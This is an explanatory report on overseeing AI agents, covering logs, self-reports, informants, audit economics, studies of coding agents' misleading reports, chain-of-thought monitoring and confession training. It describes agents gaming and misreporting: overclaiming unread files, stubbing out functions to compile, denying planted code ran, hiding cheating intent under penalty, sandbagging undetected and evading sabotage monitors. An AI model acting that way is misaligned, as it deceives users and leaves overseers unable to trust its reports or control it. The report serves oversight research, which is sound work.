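# Monitoring AI agents through logs, self-reports and human informants

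## Why an agent's account needs checking

Monitoring an AI agent means finding out what it did with a task it was given. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to do things such as open files, run code and search the web. The person who set the task usually sees the result and the agent's short account of it, but little of what happened in between. Emperors had the same problem with provincial officials, and intelligence services have it with their spies. They relied on the same sources that an AI user has now: records made during the work, the agent's own account, and reports from third parties. All of these can mislead, and people and AI agents have falsified all of them.

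Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a computational biology lab that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one test, an agent had to use video data to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a nearby LED on and off. The lab normally calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies. The agent produced a tidy file with values within the team's tolerance, and the scientists at first considered the run a success. They later reviewed its steps and found that it had used one heavily labelled fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's mean. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team had reference values for comparison because it had built the task as a test. A scientist with new data would have no such reference and would have to redo the delegated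 analysis to check the file fully.

Larger jobs are impossible to check in full. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using many copies of Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into another programming language in 11 days. (He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.) The change added over a million lines, at a peak rate of about 1,300 a minute. At one point he wanted the parts of the program to compile, and Claude achieved this by replacing the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. A report that the code compiled would have been true but useless. Sumner read outputs by hand for much of the 11 days, but his confidence came mainly from an older test suite with a million assertions and from separate copies of Claude that reviewed each change. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes the limit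 he had run into, which is that monitoring stops being practical once it takes longer than the task itself.

### Terms

The paper's title borrows from economics. In 1976, Michael Jensen and William Meckling described a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some authority to decide. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their definition to AI. When the principal and agent have different interests or information, the principal spends resources on monitoring and the agent spends resources on giving assurances. Some loss remains because the agent still makes different decisions than the principal would have made. The fruit-fly case is an example of what Bengt Holmström in 1979 called hidden action, in which the principal observes the outcome but not the conduct that produced it.

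In this report, an agent is a human or AI that acts for a principal, the person or body that must judge whether the agent's account is true. A log is a record of actions, written as they happen by the agent or the system around it. A transcript is the log of a single AI agent's run, including its messages, tool calls and their results. A self-report is the agent's own account of what it did. An informant is a third party, human or AI, who tells the principal about an agent's conduct. A monitor is a person or program that reads logs and flags suspicious conduct, so it has only the information in those logs. Corroboration is evidence that supports a report and does not depend on the same source.

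### Who writes the record

| | Log | Self-report | Informant's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The system around the agent, or the agent | The agent | A third party |
| Who can change it | Anyone with write access to the storage, at times the agent | The agent, until it hands the report over | The informant, who can also retract it |
| Who chooses what goes in | The engineers who set up the logging, or the agent | The agent | The informant, within what he or she could see |
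| What the writer gains | An automatic system gains nothing; an agent may gain a clean record | Acceptance of the work | Money, protection, harm to a rival, or an end to the conduct |

Logs are the source least prone to self-interested distortion because they are recorded automatically, but this holds only while the agent cannot access the file. *Right to History* (2026) reviews several systems for running AI agents and finds many rules about what an agent may do, but no lasting, tamper-evident record that an outsider could verify. The paper also proposes its own remedy, which creates some incentive to overstate the gap.

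Logs can also be too long to check easily. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a team of five AI agents, had to name the two cities where US presidents were born that are farthest apart from west to east. This is more or less a trivia question, but the agents exchanged 90 messages and the log ran to 7,230 words. Investigators of the 2026 intrusions by AI agents faced far longer logs. Even someone who reads a whole log often cannot learn why an agent chose a tool or relaxed a constraint.

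Passi and Singh advise against relying on what an agent says about its own work, because explanations that a model writes after the fact are often incomplete or wrong in ways that a reader can hardly detect. The agent that did the work under review also controls every row of the table for its self-report. A human informant's account is outside the agent's control, but informants have their own motives.

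### How much a report is worth

Suppose that misconduct occurs in 1% of runs. An informant reports 80% of the true cases and wrongly accuses the agent in 5% of the clean ones. In 10,000 runs there are then 100 cases of misconduct, of which he reports 80, and 9,900 clean runs, of which he reports 495. After one report, the probability of misconduct is

80 / (80 + 495) ≈ 14%.

The informant is usually right about whether a run is bad, but most accusations are false because clean runs outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1. The accusations are still useful, because a principal who opens the logs of only the 575 flagged runs will find 80 of the 100 bad ones, while 575 runs picked at random would include about six.

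A second, equally accurate informant now accuses the same run. If the two err independently, both accuse 64 of the 100 bad runs (80% of 80) and about 25 of the clean ones (5% of 495). The probability that the run is bad rises to 64 / (64 + 24.75), or about 72%. If the second informant merely copies the first, both accuse the same 575 runs, and the probability stays at 14%. Even partial copying removes most of the gain. If the second informant copies half the time and judges independently the other half, two accusations raise the probability only to about 22%.

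The arithmetic therefore depends on where each informant got his information, which the reports themselves do not show. German intelligence believed agreeing reports from spies in wartime Britain who were double agents under a single British control. AI systems can make the same errors without any contact. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that scoring models with the same pretraining (the first and largest stage of a model's training) make correlated errors. Sumner gave his reviewing copies of Claude only the code change, without the writer's reasoning, and told them to assume that the code was wrong. This prevents the reviewers from copying the writer's argument, but they can still miss the same errors because they are the same model with the same blind spots. The older test suite is better corroboration, because its assertions do not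 depend on Claude's judgement.

Outsiders can seldom tell how independent a check on an agent is. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public artifacts of agent systems and found that records of actions were much easier to inspect than the independence of their validation. The survey covers only what developers make public, and they may have better controls that they don't publish.

### How often to check

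A principal can also use checks to make lying a bad bet. Let a lie bring the agent a gain g if it passes. If a check exposes it, the agent forfeits g and pays a further cost F. When checks fall at random with probability p and always find the truth, a lie is worth

(1 − p) × g − p × F

on average, and honesty is worth zero. Lying stops paying once p is at least g / (g + F). With g = 10 and F = 90 the threshold is 10%, so the principal can leave nine reports in ten unopened. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives the same condition for AI agents, with an added term for any difference in effort between an honest and a dishonest report. Its p is the probability of detection, which is lower than the probability of a check wherever checks can miss. If a check catches only half of all lies, the principal in the example must look at 20% of reports.

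If F is zero, the threshold is 100%. Occasional checks therefore don't deter an agent that risks nothing worse than having its work sent back, and many AI agents in use today may be in roughly that position.

According to this formula, a principal could save effort by checking rarely and punishing hard. Wang and colleagues tested this while training a language model of 1.7 billion parameters. An imperfect scoring model rewarded the model's answers, and a better scorer audited a random sample of them and fined the model for any reward it had not deserved. The researchers held the expected fine constant while varying the audit rate and the size of the fine, from a fine of 50 on 2% of answers to a fine of 5 on 20%. Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones. Judges, which were also language models, compared the trained model's answers with those of its starting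 version, and the rate at which they preferred the trained model's answers rose by about 4 percentage points with each tenfold increase in audit probability. By that measure, rare heavy fines barely improved on no audits (67.2% against 66.6%), though they halved the share of undeserved reward. Auditing 5% of answers and taking back the undeserved reward without a fine added 1.4 points, which fits the case of F = 0.

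The researchers attribute part of the result to how training works, because a rare, very large fine lets a few answers dominate an update. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about how penalties shape a small model during training than about a finished agent that weighs its chances of being discovered, which is what the formula describes.

Checking reports takes time and money, and Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked which reports are worth checking. In his model, only one party knows how a venture turned out, and the other must pay to learn the truth. If each kind of report is either always or never checked, the best contract resembles a loan. The borrower pays a set sum, and the lender checks the returns only when the borrower claims they were too low to pay it. Claims of success need no check, because a borrower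 gains nothing by pretending that he can pay. Townsend also showed, in an example with two possible outcomes, that checking low claims only some of the time can do better, because it saves part of the cost while the threat of a check keeps the borrower honest. He assumed that a check always reveals the truth.

Checks need to target the claim that a liar would want to make. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) simulated a perfectly calculating agent that had to report how much each of several factors had influenced an answer. When the chance of a check depended on the report itself, the agent's best strategy was to leave out 36.9% of the factors that had mattered. When the chance did not depend on the report, the agent reported everything truthfully. A mixed rule with a 10% floor of checks that did not depend on the report recovered about 98% of the truth.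 An AI agent usually benefits from claiming that the work is finished and nothing went wrong, so a principal who investigates only the runs in which the agent admits to trouble teaches it to admit less.

It is uncertain how far this applies to AI agents. The formula assumes that the agent chooses to lie, but the agent in the fly lab may have made a mistake, which no penalty would have deterred. The formula also assumes that the agent values what it could lose. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, points out that AI models do not betray anyone for money or ego, the usual means of influencing human insiders. A deployed model may also not remember earlier penalties, in which case it has no experience from which to estimate p.

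Random checks may also fail if an agent can tell which runs the principal will check, because the 10% chance of a check becomes 100% on those runs and zero on the rest. Graves reports that Anthropic, using a technique that turns a model's internal activity into readable text, found signs that two Claude models more often believed they were being tested than their answers indicated. However, a principal can pause an AI agent, copy it and question the copy, which no spymaster could do with a spy. That should make some checks easier than they have ever been with people.

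### Collusion between supervisor and supervised

Most principals also delegate the checking, and must then rely on the supervisor's account. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, the working paper for his 1986 article of the same name, gives the example of a production engineer who samples a worker's pieces and reports how many are faulty. If the engineer draws a fixed wage and takes nothing from the worker, he has no reason to lie. If the worker can secretly reward him, both benefit when the engineer reports fewer faults and they share the gain. In the starkest version of the model, the principal learns nothing from the supervisor however much he pays him, so he would not hire one. Tirole expected the hidden rewards to be mostly something other than money. He also argued that long relationships make such bargains easier to keep, which would explain why organisations bring in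 outside consultants and move officials from post to post.

An AI monitor can favour an AI agent without a deal between them. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, scoring models rated answers from models that shared their pretraining about 0.1 standard deviations higher than other scoring models did. Further training against a related scorer did not widen that advantage, so the bias did not make scorers easier for related models to exploit. The models were small and had no way to offer each other anything in return.

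## Coding agents' final reports compared with their logs

Three studies from the autumn of 2026 compared coding agents' final reports with records of the agents' actions, and together found three kinds of misleading report. An omission leaves out something the reader needed to know, though every sentence in the report may be true. An overclaim describes work the agent did not do. A false denial states that something did not happen when it did.

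A single log entry can disprove an agent's denial. Disproving an overclaim takes a complete log, because the reader has to establish that there is no entry for the claimed action. Omissions are the hardest to judge, because a log can show that the agent left something out but not that the reader needed it.

### How much reports leave out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) uses SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. The sessions involve 15 model versions, and 83% of them come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Of these sessions, 5,115 had both a final report and a log of tool calls. A language model split each report into claims. A program then matched claims to the first log entry with the same file name or command, and a language model matched most of the rest. On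 average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its log.

Much of this is because the reports are short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, and the method matched each claim to at most one action. A report with four accurate claims about 59 actions could therefore score no higher than 4/59, or 6.8%. The average is higher because it includes short sessions, where a few claims cover more of the log. A sentence such as "I ran the tests after every change" counts as one action even if the agent ran them ten times. Most readers also don't want to hear about every file the agent looked at.

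The researchers also had a model read only the report and list the types of action it implied, such as reading files or running commands. They scored the list against the log with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that drops when entries are missing or invented. The average was 0.20 and the median 0.14. A reader who correctly inferred four of 59 actions, and no others, would score 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13, so this result too is about what one would expect from short reports.

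In sessions where developers later changed or deleted lines the agent had written, the agent's reports omitted about 1.6 percentage points more of its actions than in other sessions, after adjustment for session length and the numbers of actions and claims. That is about one more omitted action in a session of 59. With 4,796 sessions, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is far too small for a developer to use as a warning sign. It also does not show that incomplete reports lead to corrections, because hard tasks could cause both and developers rewrite code for many reasons besides an agent's mistakes. Omissions could still be harmful, since a developer who never learned of a problem would not have corrected it.

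Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusion about how many claims were false, because their model judge was too lenient. In a sample of 99 claims, it accepted 67% as supported by the log, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, had people check 435 reports from the same collection against the records. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. They also examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these claims, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside real edits and passing tests. This second group contains only errors that a user noticed, so subtler kinds are probably more common than these figures indicate. Both studies depend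 on developers who agreed to publish their logs, and neither covers private company code.

### Claims of work that the agent did not do

Real sessions seldom come with a list of everything the agent should have done. For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) therefore built OverclaimBench, a test in which the required work could be counted. They gave 12 models five review jobs, including auditing the 100 files of a billing service for security, vetting 240 mathematical proofs and planning a software team's work from 519 documents. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs. The eight commercial models ran in their makers' own command-line programs, and the four open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) ran in Claude Code.

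The researchers counted a file as opened if a tool call returned at least one line unique to that file. This test is generous, since an agent could get credit for a long file after seeing only one line of it. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each report with the list of opened and unopened files, and classed reports on incomplete reviews as overclaims, omissions or admissions.

Agents left at least one required file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, in 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted the gap. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Misleading reports followed 59% of incomplete runs for Claude Opus 5, the lowest share of any model, and 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, the highest. All 36 of Opus 5's misleading reports contained an explicit false claim, while xAI's Grok-4.6 produced 54 reports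 that omitted the gap and eight that made a false claim.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full. GPT-5.6-terra, which had to review a payments service before release, accurately wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but did not mention that it had left 85 of them unopened. The prompts had asked the agents to explain how they scoped their reviews, so this omission is more serious than a failure to list every command. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 reported in one run that it had read 74 proofs line by line, and named 113 unread ones as the main gap in its review.

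The researchers had planted defects in the files, so they could measure how many the agents missed. Agents that overclaimed missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, so an honest report was not a sign of a thorough review, but users could learn from it that the review was unfinished.

Six of the models repeated the jobs with subagents either required or forbidden. Subagents are additional AI agents that take on part of a task. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%, which the researchers present as a failure to improve honesty. But the total number of misleading reports matters more to a user, and it fell from 276 to 183.

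These rates do not apply to everyday work. The study used only five jobs, which the researchers made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. The judge gave the same verdict all eight times on 91% of the incomplete runs, though those verdicts could still be wrong.

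### Denying that code had run

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, examined what agents reported about a security problem they had not caused. Python programs routinely load standard modules, which are files of ready-made code. If the working folder contains a file with the same name as a module, Python may load that file instead, which is called module shadowing. An attacker can use this to run code without sending the agent any instructions. In the experiment, the planted file wrote a harmless marker to disk and then passed the program on to the real module, so the agent's task still worked.

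Fifteen models each made six attempts at a one-sentence request to process some data. In half of the 90 trials, the planted file had the name of a module that agents usually load directly. In the other half, it replaced a module that other libraries load in the background. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every change to the files. The researchers matched these records to the agent's commands by time and counted the planted code as having run only when both sources confirmed it.

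In 49 of the 62 trials in which the code ran, the agent finished without mentioning the problem. Three of the other 13 reports said that the code had not run, although the monitor had recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. The trial with 19 executions used GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its report was arguably worse than not mentioning the problem, because a user told that a suspicious file had never run would have had little reason to look for damage.

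Inspecting the folder afterwards would not always have exposed the problem. In ten of the 62 trials, the agent deleted or overwrote the marker. In another trial, the agent saved its own report where the marker would have been, although the planted code had never run. Only the history of file changes distinguished these cases.

Three denials are too few to estimate a useful rate. Even if the 13 reports were a random sample, the true share of false denials could be between about 8% and 50%. Each model had only three attempts under each condition, which is too few to rank the models. All the agents ran in one simple program on a machine without network access, and some may have suspected they were being tested. The request did not ask for a security report, which makes the 49 omissions easier to excuse than the three denials.

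### Why the reports are wrong

Reports leave out most actions because they have to be short, but that doesn't explain the overclaims. "I read one of the 240 proofs" is only two words longer than "I read all 240 proofs", and a false denial makes a report longer than leaving the subject out would.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much a better report of the same length could convey. They recorded agents on 37 coding tasks and had a model write 4,799 questions about matters such as failed attempts and remaining risks. A model that read only the agents' reports answered 52% correctly, against 93% with the full record. They then had a model rewrite a selection of the reports at about the same length using the full record, and accuracy on those rose from 67% to 75%. Better selection therefore recovered some of the lost information, but not all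 of it. Many of the questions concern details that no supervisor would ask about, but the gap between report and full record was still 36 points on those that two models both judged relevant to supervision.

A second possible cause is lost context. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when a session approaches that limit, the program around the agent replaces earlier text with a summary. This process, called compaction, can cause errors. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them the agent was following an entry in such a summary. After compaction, an agent cannot tell the summary's established facts from the summariser's guesses. Annotators for *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a test of such summaries, also check whether agents skip unfinished work or claim to have completed it after compaction.

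Compaction is too rare to explain most of the misleading reports, though. *TraceLab* (2026) found it in 9.7% of coding sessions, and in only 4.5% of those with Claude. The files for each OverclaimBench job fitted within the context limits of all eight commercial models, and the agent that opened one proof had almost nothing to forget. The module-shadowing trials had a median of only 11 steps. In at least 33 of the 49 where the final report didn't mention the problem, the agent had written something that showed it knew about the risk. When Xu and colleagues questioned agents directly, the agents answered 94% of the questions correctly, so they had information that they had left out of their reports.

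The errors also mostly make the work look better than it was. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which models build and improve other agents, compared the builders' final reports with their records. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. If the errors came only from poor memory, agents should sometimes report less than they did.

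Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards agents for appearing to finish their work. If a grader sees only the final message, an agent that admits to unread files may score lower than one that claims to have read everything. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported, so they never learned to distinguish doing the work from claiming it. Neither idea was tested in the study, but there is some evidence for the first. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure. Three later OpenAI models, all versions of GPT-5.6, still misled in 94% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. It is unclear how much the honesty training helped, because there was no version without it for comparison. Yang,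 He and colleagues cite another case, in which a model trained to predict the results of an agent's actions learned to add assurances of success, which raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate. Training that rewards the appearance of success is the best explanation so far for the overclaims, although the evidence is indirect.

None of the three studies measured whether the agents meant to deceive. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can faithfully report a mistaken judgement. The false denials may be of this kind, because the planted code could run in the background without the agent loading it by name. Some false claims in the proof review also look like mistakes. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model only a flawed proof, it sometimes restated the faulty step in its correct form and certified that it had checked every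 line. It may have recognised a familiar argument and not checked the proof as written.

If an agent opens one file and claims to have opened 240, an honest mistake is less plausible because the correct number is in its own transcript. Still, the model may have written a typical closing sentence for a review without checking it against anything. Chains of thought and separate confessions may be better evidence of what the model knew, but the model writes those too. Comparing the report with the log reveals false claims whether they are lies or mistakes.

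### Checking a claim against the log

The easiest way for a user to check a report is to take a single claim, ask which action would have shown it to be true, and then look for that action and its result in the log. In one SWE-chat session, an agent reported "All tests pass." The log contained twelve entries for reading files and running commands, but every command was a text search through the test files. The agent had never run the tests, so it had no basis for its claim, although they might have passed.

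Many logs contain an entry that could be mistaken for the one that supports a claim. The table lists the evidence to look for for each of several common claims, most of which come from the cases in these studies.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | A test run after the last edit, with no failures in the result | A search through the test files |
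| "All clean" | The full output of the code checker, without errors | A line giving the number of files checked |
| "Pushed to the pull request" | A successful upload to the branch that the pull request uses | An upload to another branch or repository |
| "Deployed and healthy" | A health check that names the new version | A health check of the old version |
| "Read all 240 files" | Text from 240 different files in the tool results | A list of 240 file names |
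| "The file never ran" | A complete execution record, outside the agent's control, with no run in it | The absence of traces in the folder |

The pull-request row comes from a case that Yang, He and colleagues describe. (A pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project.) An agent merged some code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the code to the project's main repository, and the pull request used a contributor's own copy. The agent had taken every action it reported, and the user noticed the error only because the pull request still showed conflicts. The order of log entries also matters, because an agent can change a file after last running it. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a final file that differed from every version it had run.

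Checking every claim this way would take too long, so it makes sense to start with the claims people will rely on when deciding whether to accept, merge or deploy the work. When users challenged a false or unsupported claim in SWE-chat, resolving it took a median of three further user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded processing time, excluding the user's time between messages.

Yang, He and colleagues built a detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the log. It caught 87% of the claims that their annotators marked as unfaithful, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught only 60% when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The detector did worse when a claim rested on an ordinary inference. For example, it flagged an agent's claim that an installation had created a file, because the agent had not looked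 at the file afterwards, even though the installation command normally creates it.

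## Training language models to report their own misconduct

Coding agents' final reports are unreliable partly because the agents write them for the person who decides whether to accept the work. Most current models also write a chain of thought, in which they work through a problem in ordinary language before they answer or act. This text sometimes contains a plan to cheat. In chain-of-thought monitoring, developers have other models read it and flag suspicious passages.

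An agent's chain of thought may not match the computation behind its answer, but it can still be more candid than a final report. Developers usually reward only the answer, so the only pressure on the reasoning is to be useful for the task, as Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. A model that plans to cheat therefore earns no extra reward by leaving the plan out of its reasoning.

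### Punishing bad thoughts

A model's reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to its misconduct if developers punish what they read there. The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025). OpenAI trained a reasoning model and used GPT-4o, another of its models, to read the reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*. The model often announced its intentions, with phrases such as "Let's hack", before it subverted a test, and GPT-4o could detect the cheating from these passages. When OpenAI then penalised the model for such thoughts during training, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the model learned to hide its intent.

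A model can avoid this kind of penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and it loses no task reward by leaving the cheating unmentioned. The researchers therefore lost a warning sign while most of the cheating continued. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025), written by a group that included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called chain-of-thought monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity".

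### How much the reasoning leaves out

A model's reasoning can omit important influences even if nobody has punished the model for mentioning them. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the reasoning and the answer for words related to the hint. Both contained such words in 32.4% of these cases, only the reasoning did in 55.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would have missed most of the hints that the reasoning mentioned.

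The share of cases in which a model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning varied widely, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. These figures are rough, because searching for words such as "source" or "pattern" finds passages unrelated to the hint and misses paraphrases. Some of the models would also have chosen the same wrong answer without a hint.

One explanation for such omissions is that the model did not need to reason. If it can answer a question at once, it may add the chain of thought afterwards as a justification. The reasoning should be more reliable on harder problems, where the model has to write out steps to reach the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on difficult problems, including medical diagnoses, in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They looked separately at problems where the model had less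 than a 1% chance of giving the answer without a chain of thought.

They removed one fact about the patient at a time and measured how often the model still reached the right diagnosis. Suppose that it is right 60% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 45% when it does not. Then at least

(0.60 − 0.45) / 0.60 = 25%

of its correct answers depended on the patient's sex, and reliable reasoning should mention that influence at least that often. In the real experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers and a clinical attribute at least 24%, and the reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. The models were fairly small, and a patient's sex is often a legitimate reason for a diagnosis, so this is not evidence of concealed misconduct. It does show that a model can need its reasoning to reach an answer and still leave out something that shaped it. The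 researchers expect monitoring to work better if the misconduct itself takes many consecutive steps of thought, as a complicated plan would.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and acknowledged in a *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, as Astra more often wrote a chain of thought that was empty or nearly so. Much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, but it remained in some tests. In one test with health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. Astra also used milder language. In coding tasks that it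 could not solve honestly, it often described a workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing a constraint.

OpenAI also tested whether models could control their reasoning on request, for example by avoiding certain words. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed 60.9% of such instructions, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. One instruction was to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly.

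A model with this much control could use it to hide misconduct. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform in evaluations without being noticed, it succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task required inside unrelated text. Astra should therefore be able to conceal only misconduct simple enough to carry out without written reasoning, but it can do much more without written reasoning than earlier models could.

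OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly grade Astra's reasoning to any significant extent, so the mechanism from March 2025 probably does not explain the decline. OpenAI is still looking for the cause. During training, Astra became better at controlling its reasoning and at doing tasks without reasoning.

Monitors can also read an agent's actions, and those that read only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. In one test, though, this was because Astra hid confidential figures more clumsily. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage OpenAI's services in a simulation, a sensitive monitor that read both actions and reasoning caught almost all of the sabotage. The company's normal monitoring system did less well, and sometimes did not give the sabotage a high enough priority to alert the security team. Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI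 told it to, but its reasoning was also shorter and less informative in tests without that instruction. In OpenAI's tests of the models' behavior, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

Other companies have reported similar difficulties. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites warnings from Anthropic about its most powerful models and from Google DeepMind about Gemini 4 Argon, although Google DeepMind still considers Argon's reasoning legible and informative. The companies mostly rely on private tests that outsiders cannot repeat, so it is hard to tell whose models have become less monitorable, or by how much.

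### How confession training works

OpenAI's system card describes confessions as one method that could supplement chain-of-thought monitoring. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, a December 2025 paper by Manas Joglekar and colleagues, introduced the method. OpenAI summarised the paper in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025).

The model answers a request as usual, and the developers' ordinary reward system scores the answer. A system message then prompts the model to write a confession about it. The model lists all the instructions that the answer should have followed, including unstated ones, and assesses whether it followed each one, giving reasons. It also lists any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls. A second reward model, the judge, scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. Training uses the judge's score to adjust only the confession,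 and nothing the model admits affects the reward for its answer.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts would be hard and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the count was right, which could fool a judge that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model marked the word-count instruction as not followed and wrote that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

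The judge must decide whether the model's account fits the evidence, but does not need to know the right answer in advance. Developers can therefore train confessions on ordinary tasks, without building special tests in which they know what the model did wrong. If they already knew about every violation, they could penalise the violations directly and would have little need for confessions.

### Why the rewards must be separate

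Barak and colleagues compare the arrangement to an anonymous tip line that lets wrongdoers report themselves, collect a reward and keep what they gained from the offence.

Suppose, using figures from Barak and colleagues, that a coding task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat has a 50% chance. A pass earns the model 1 point, and it earns another if the judge accepts its confession. The judge accepts 80% of truthful reports and 50% of false denials. The table gives the average total for each course of action, first with separate rewards and then under a rule that cancels the points for the answer if the model admits cheating.

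| What the model does | Separate rewards | Admission cancels the answer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly and reports truthfully | 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 |
| Cheats and confesses | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Cheats and denies it | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

With separate rewards, a model that has cheated does better to confess. If confessing cancels the answer's reward, the best course is to cheat and deny it, and training would teach the model to lie. A smaller cost could have the same effect. If h is the chance that the judge accepts an honest confession, d the chance that it accepts a denial and c the cost of confessing, honesty pays only when

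h − c > d.

In the example, any cost above 0.3 makes denial the better choice.

The middle column also shows that confessions do not stop the cheating, because the model still gets more reward by cheating than by trying honestly. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to discover misconduct, and developers have to prevent it by other means. The actual training does not add the two rewards together as the table does, which matters because a model trained on the total might learn to misbehave in ways that are easy to confess.

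The separation covers only the reward the model receives in training. Developers who learn of misconduct from a confession will presumably try to train it away. A model with the goal of preserving its current behaviour would therefore have a reason not to confess, even if confessing did not lower its reward. OpenAI did not design its experiments to test a model with such a goal.

Confession training also changes the weights, or internal parameters, that produce the model's ordinary answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an alternative that trains a small set of additional weights to produce honest reports. Developers switch these weights off while the model does its normal work, so training them cannot affect its ordinary answers.

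### How well the models confessed

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke misconduct, including making false factual claims, ignoring instructions, cheating on tests and scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). Averaged across these tasks, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

The 4.4% is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher unless the model broke an instruction every time. If the model broke an instruction in half of the cases, it failed to confess to 8.8% of its violations, and if it did so in only a tenth, that share rises to 44%. In some of the tests for cheating, it confessed to nearly 90% of violations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025).

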